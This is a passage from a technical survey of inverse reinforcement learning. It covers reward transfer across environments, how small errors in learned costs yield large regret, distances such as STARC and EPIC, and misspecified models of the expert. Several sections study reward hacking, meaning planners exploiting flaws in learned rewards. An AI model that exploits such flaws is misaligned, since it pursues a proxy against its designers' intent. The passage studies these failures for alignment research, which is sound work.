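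The unknown offset is a shaping term, so with exact values and an endless task, any choice of offset would produce the same policy. But Chen and colleagues got worse results on every task when they left the offset out. This may be due to approximation error or to the way episodes end. If a planner treats arrival in X as the end of the episode, it never counts the −0.1 per step that cancels the 0.9. The shaped costs are then 0.9 and 0.5, and the planner picks action 2 even without a swap. Chen and colleagues' method sets the value of final states to zero, which rules out this kind of shaping.

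They also measured how well the recovered rewards correlate with the true ones. On the four retraining tasks, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.63 to 0.78 for the best baseline on each task. Shaping does affect this measure, but even harmless shaping can lower the correlation. In the swap example, the shaped cost works perfectly in the original environment, yet its correlation with the true cost is only 0.25 over the four state-action pairs, counting X and Y once each.

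Retraining in changed environments is more informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered rewards from two experts in a 6×6 grid, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind. They then used these rewards to plan in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action had the effect of another. The true rewards were attached to random state-action pairs, so reassigning the actions' effects was a real test, whereas it may have been harmless in Viano and colleagues' gridworld. Regret fell in both new grids as stronger wind increased the angle between the training environments. The method needed many demonstrations, and the experiments used up to a million per expert.

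In the largest comparison, Villin and colleagues generated random problems with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and tested it on 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst-case regret, multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments differ evenly from each other and for lists whose environments differ unevenly.

| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
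|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycling | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME (one robust policy from varied environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Recovered cost, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation), one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

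Planning with a cost recovered from demonstrations in one environment did worse than copying the expert's policy. A cost recovered from several environments did far better on the even list. The simulated experts followed the entropy model exactly and the learner knew the temperature, so these results measure how the choice of environments affects performance when the model of the expert is correct.

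Freezing the cost before looking at the target also has a statistical drawback. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with estimating the source reward and the target's action values jointly. If the fitted source reward doesn't quite satisfy its own Bellman equation, freezing it carries the discrepancy into the target, while joint estimation cancels it to first order. The paper's bounds on regret in the target shrink as the inverse fourth root of the number of samples for both approaches, so halving either bound takes 16 times as much data.

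Hao and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight treatments, changing the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature between source and target. They fixed the shaping by assuming that the reward for giving no treatment was known. They measured regret against the reward selected by this assumption, so the test measures estimation error and takes the assumption as correct.

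At the lowest target temperature and with the fewest demonstrations, joint estimation reduced the squared error in the target's values from 83 to 7, but it reduced the regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. A third method, which started from the frozen solution and learned a correction, also had a regret of 0.168. Yet the squared error in its reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for joint estimation and 5.6 for the frozen reward.

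## When small errors in the cost or the expert model cause large regret

A large error in the reward did no harm in the sepsis simulator. It is more dangerous when a cost that is almost right on average leads a planner to a terrible policy. This can happen when the error lies in a part of the problem that the data barely cover. The learner may also have a wrong model of how the expert turns preferences into behaviour, in which case it will recover the wrong cost even with unlimited data.

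### Errors where the data are thin

Suppose a learned cost is correct except for one action, which makes up 0.1% of the data and whose learned cost is too low by 1. The average error is only 0.001. But a planner searches for low costs, so it tends to find such errors, and if it takes this action at every step, its regret can be 1 per step. Checking the cost on fresh data from the same source may not reveal the error, because 1,000 test samples have a 37% chance of containing no example of the action.

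In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low error on the data, yet optimising it produces a policy with large regret. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

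A coverage bound like the earlier one for the entropy model shows how both can be true. Let $\bar\eta$ be the average absolute error on the data. If neither the planner's policy nor the best policy visits any state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, claim (c) holds with

$$f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+2C\bar\eta .$$

If every pair makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, then $C\le 1/p$, so a small enough error is always safe. The rarest pair determines how small the error must be. For $p=0.001$, keeping the added regret below 0.1 takes an average error of 0.00005.

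Suppose a bad policy visits only state-action pairs that make up a share $q$ of the data. If the learned cost is zero on those pairs and correct everywhere else, its average error is at most $q$, but the bad policy is optimal for it. In a large environment, this can happen even when the data is spread evenly. If there are a million pairs and the bad policy visits 20 of them, $q$ is 0.00002.

A common remedy is to penalise the planner for moving away from a reference policy, often the one that produced the data. Suppose action A costs 0.1 and action C costs 1, the reference policy takes C with probability 0.1% and A otherwise, and the learned cost of C is 0. Without a penalty, the planner picks C, which costs 0.9 more than A. With a relative-entropy penalty of weight λ, it multiplies the reference odds of C by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$. The probability of C rises only to 0.27% at λ = 0.1, but to 96%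 at λ = 0.01.

A strong penalty helps by keeping the planner close to the reference policy, but this also discourages good actions that the reference rarely takes. A larger cost error can also outweigh the penalty. If the learned cost of C were −0.59, a planner with λ = 0.1 would take C half the time, while the average error would still be only 0.0016. Clipping learned costs to the range of the true ones prevents this failure, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist under regularised optimisation. Zhao and colleagues' pessimism seems a more direct remedy, since it turns errors on rare actions into harmless overestimates of their cost.

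When an algorithm trains a policy alongside its cost, the two adapt to each other, so that policy's performance can hide errors in the cost. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that some rewards learned from preferences failed when used to train a new policy from scratch.

### Which distances between costs bound regret

Average error and Euclidean distance are both poor measures of whether a recovered cost function is safe to optimise. For example, multiplying a cost function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions with nearly equal values that rank policies in opposite order.

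The most cautious requirement would be that changing the policy to lower the learned cost never raises the true cost. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward with this property unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Over the set of all policies, this requirement can almost never be met, because the learned and true rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same value. A usable distance between costs therefore has to measure how badly their rankings disagree.

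Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, construct such distances in three steps. The first step replaces each cost by a standard representative, so that costs which differ only by shaping become identical. One way is to pick a reference policy π, compute its expected total cost $V^\pi$ from each state, and form

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s).$$

This is the change in total cost from taking $a$ once and then following π. With an optimal expert as the reference policy, these numbers are the penalties in the formula for feasible costs. The second step divides by a measure of size, such as the gap between the worst and the best policy. The third step measures the distance between the two results.

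If the third step uses the largest difference $d$ between corresponding entries, the link to regret takes one line. Any policy's performance under the two standardised costs differs by at most $d$, so the earlier bound for costs that are close in every entry applies. Let $r$ and $\hat r$ be the gaps between the worst and the best policy under the true and the recovered cost. Undoing the scaling gives claim (c) with

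$$f(\varepsilon)=r\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\hat r}+2d\Big).$$

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the learned cost ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching from the second to the first raises the true cost by at most a constant times $r\,d$. They call a distance with this property sound. They also prove that there is always some such switch that raises the true cost by at least another constant times $r\,d$, a property they call completeness. Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors.

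However, the lower bound concerns any two policies, while claim (c) concerns only near-optimal ones. In the one-state problem, with "always A" as the reference policy, the safe cost $(0,1,1)$ and the true cost $(0,0.1,1)$ give $d=0.9$, which makes the upper bound on regret useless. The lower bound is also correct, because the safe cost is the same for B and C, although switching from B to C raises the true cost by 0.9. But a competent planner that uses the safe cost takes neither B nor C. So a small STARC distance is sufficient for claim (c) but not necessary. Skalse and colleagues describe their notion of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

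EPIC, an older distance by Gleave and coauthors, can be computed without the dynamics. It first removes shaping from each of the two rewards by averaging over randomly drawn states and actions, because harmless shaping can lower the correlation between raw rewards. It then takes the correlation ρ between the results and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, so a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of about 0.07.

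EPIC also gives an upper bound on regret that holds in every environment, which is attractive for transfer. But the bound is proportional to the overall size of the true reward. Where actions barely affect what happens, the rewards can be large while the best and worst policies perform almost equally well, and a policy can then lose the entire difference between them even when the EPIC distance is small. EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, since it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically under any dynamics.

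Skalse and colleagues compared these distances with actual regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random problems with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for the STARC distance, 0.78 for EPIC built from the same norms, and 0.78 for DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses the dynamics but has no known regret bound. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a purely shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct value is 0 and the maximum is 2. The estimates still ranked the candidate rewards in a sensible order, but they were too inaccurate to certify a recovered reward. Like the retraining scores, all these distances require the true cost, so a user with only demonstrations cannot compute them.

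### A wrong model of the expert

A behaviour model is a rule that turns a cost into a policy. If the learner assumes one rule and the expert follows another, the learner looks for a cost that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule, and more data only make it surer of the answer. (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study a different mismatch, in which the learner is unable to reproduce the expert's policy, and bound the loss of the learned policy.)

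In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which mismatches are harmless for the usual models, which are exact optimality, the entropy model and Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{-Q^\star(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $Q^\star$ is the lowest achievable total cost after taking the action. The entropy model has the same form, but its values also include the entropy bonus the expert expects to collect later.

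| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies | Mismatches that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None; the ranking is not identifiable |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Entropy model | No simple description | A wrong temperature |

With the Boltzmann model, the recovered cost has the right optimal policy however slightly the expert favours the best action, but this protects only planners that find an exact optimum. Suppose an expert in the one-state problem takes A 40% of the time, B 21% and C 39%. The expert takes A, the best action, most often, so A is also optimal under the recovered cost. At temperature 1, though, that cost makes C only 0.025 worse than A, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.03 may choose C and have regret 1.

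Confusing the two random models can be worse. The expert in the two-room example went left 53% of the time because the entropy bonus favoured the room with two exits. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the total cost of going left is 0.12 lower. A perfect planner then goes left and incurs 0.5 more cost than necessary.

These results only consider whether a recovered cost has the same optimal policies (or ranking of policies) as the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the error by STARC distance and reaches more negative conclusions. It shows that no behaviour model in which the policy varies continuously with the cost is robust to changes in the observed policy, however small.

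The Euclidean example above shows why. At temperature 1, an expert for whom A is 0.01 better than B takes A 50.25% of the time, and an expert with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. The two experts' policies are nearly identical, but their costs are at the maximum STARC distance. Requiring all costs to have the same overall size doesn't help, because $(0.5,0.51)$ and $(0.51,0.5)$ are equally large.

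This theorem weakens claim (c) less than it seems to. STARC distance is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap is 0.01 here, so choosing the wrong action has a regret of only 0.01. The theorem does not apply to a learner who knows that costs lie in $[0,1]$ and that the best and worst policies differ by at least some fixed amount, because small errors in the policy then lead to proportionally small errors in the cost. But under transfer, a tiny preference can cause large regret, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample.

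### The wrong discount factor or dynamics

Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the recovered cost at a STARC distance of nearly 0.5 or more from the true cost, where 0.5 means roughly unrelated preferences. This holds for every expert model that is unaffected by shaping, provided actions have some effect on the next state. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities if the model depends only on expected costs. Such errors are realistic, since studies of how people discount the future disagree widely.

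In their example for the discount factor, an agent can reach a goal directly or through a stop on the way. Raising the cost of entering the stop by $\gamma_1x$ and lowering the cost of leaving it by $x$ cancel out for an expert with discount factor $\gamma_1$. With discount factor $\gamma_2$, the same changes increase the cost of the detour by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$, and a large enough $x$ can reverse any preference between the routes.

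The example for transitions is a grid in which a move to the right sometimes slips diagonally. If costs may depend on the next cell, one cost could assign −1 to every rightward step, and another could assign 1 to a straight step and −2 to a diagonal one. When a rightward move goes straight a third of the time, both costs average −1, so no expert's behaviour in the slippery grid can show which is true. Without slipping, moving right lowers the total under the first cost but raises it under the second.

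The damage comes entirely from shaping, and the entropy model shows how much of it there can be. Suppose the learner assumes $\gamma_1$ and the truth is $\gamma_2$. The recovered cost has the form $-\lambda\log\pi_E+V-\gamma_1PV$, where $PV$ is the expected value of $V$ at the next state and the learner's normalisation determines $V$. Rewrite it as

$$\big[-\lambda\log\pi_E+V-\gamma_2PV\big]+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)PV .$$

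The bracket is consistent with the expert's policy under the correct discount factor, so it gives every policy the correct regret. Only the last term is an error. If $V$ varies by at most $W$ between states, claim (c) holds with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|\,W$ for a planner that uses $\gamma_2$. If the discount factors differ by 0.01, the added regret is at most 0.01 for $W=1$ and 0.2 for $W=20$. In the theorem, no mismatch is safe because $W$ can grow without limit.

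A wrong transition law adds an error of the same kind, and the earlier bound for changed dynamics covers it. Choosing $V=0$ removes both errors, because $-\lambda\log\pi_E$ involves neither the discount factor nor the dynamics. The planner still needs the correct discount factor and dynamics, and $V=0$ may not be available if the cost must have a particular form, such as depending only on the state. The impossibility theorems therefore describe what can happen with some cost consistent with a wrong model, and a careful choice of normalisation can avoid that outcome in the original environment.

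### Can behaviour reveal rationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that one cannot fix a wrong behaviour model by learning the model and the cost together from behaviour alone. They call the behaviour model a planner and look for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce the observed policy. Any reward belongs to such a pair, because one can combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

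If the planner is unrestricted, any cost could be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and coauthors, which implies that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some possible reward. A choice between two actions attains this bound. If one action costs 0 and the other costs 1, choosing by coin flip gives an expected regret of 1/2. An imitator is still guaranteed to perform about as well as the expert, because that guarantee doesn't require the expert to be rational, but this no longer implies that the imitator is near-optimal.

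A preference for simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this limit. One combines the zero reward with a planner that ignores it. Another combines a planner that looks only at the next reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, which is the policy-encoding cost again. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains more information than the behaviour alone, so its shortest program should be longer.

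Simplicity also cannot determine the reward's sign. If the correct planner and reward are both reversed, so that the planner minimizes the opposite reward, the policy is the same and the program is only slightly longer. The formal argument is weakened because program length depends on the programming language, and the correct pair could be the shortest in a language designed for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined satisfactorily.

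A more practical reply is to restrict which planners the learner considers. Some researchers allow only a short list of known biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the bias and the preferences together. Others have the learner infer the planner from people's behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known, then assume that people plan the same way in the new task. Both approaches can work, and neither contradicts the theorem, because each adds an assumption that behaviour in the new task cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest using the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For claim (c), any theorem about a recovered cost needs an assumption about the expert's rationality, because the set of possible true costs always depends on one.

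### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) replaces the premise of optimality with a weaker one, in which each demonstrator $k$ has a declared suboptimality level $\varepsilon_k$. The joint set contains every cost $c$ with $\Delta_c(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k$ for all $k$. If a declared level is too low, the set may exclude the true cost. When the levels are unknown, the paper suggests tuning them as settings, which gives up the guarantee.

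The main theorems bound how suboptimal the truly optimal policy $\pi^\star$ can be under any cost in the joint set, even though no one has demonstrated that policy. The first bound is the distance from the optimal occupancy measure to some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the mixture's average declared level. This bound is useful only if the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal.

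The second theorem instead requires coverage, meaning that for each cost under which $\pi^\star$ does badly, some demonstrator must rule that cost out. A demonstrator does this if its suboptimality under a correct cost is so close to its declared level that switching to the bad cost pushes it above that level.

A simpler argument shows why coverage can replace quality. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average occupancy measure of the demonstrators and $\bar\varepsilon$ their average declared level. Suppose they visit every state-action pair at least β times as often as $\pi^\star$ does. Then $\bar\mu$ is a mixture of $\mu_{\pi^\star}$, with weight β, and some other valid occupancy measure. Suboptimality averages over mixtures and is never negative, so for every cost in the joint set

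$$\beta\,\Delta_c(\pi^\star)\le\bar\varepsilon,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Delta_c(\pi^\star)\le\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

With $\bar\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy is within 0.05 of optimal for all these costs. In the same situation, the distance in the first theorem could be as large as 1.6, which would make that bound useless.

These bounds are all versions of claim (b), with $\pi^\star$ in place of the expert. A constant reward satisfies every declared level and makes $\pi^\star$ exactly optimal, so the bounds hold for it. To avoid such rewards, the paper selects the reward in the joint set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. If the bound reaches zero and this reward lies in the relative interior of the feasible set for $\pi^\star$, exact planning recovers the optimal behaviour, as with a single optimal expert.

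In the first experiment, demonstrators cross a 20×20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knows only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the suboptimality of $\pi^\star$ under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method stayed near 0.55 because it treated the demonstrators' detours as preferences. Every demonstrator's declared level was 0.1, and the rewards sum to one over 2,000 state-action pairs. Any reward with no entry above 0.1 automatically meets every declared level, so the selection rule probably accounts for much of the result. A constant reward would also score zero, so a low score doesn't show that the recovered reward is informative.

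The second experiment avoids that problem. Five demonstrators each know how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learns from them to score solutions. The test measures how often the model prefers a fully correct solution to one with at most one wrong tool call, so a constant reward would score 0.5. The new method averaged 0.70 and the maximum-entropy method averaged 0.32, so the maximum-entropy method usually preferred the flawed solution.
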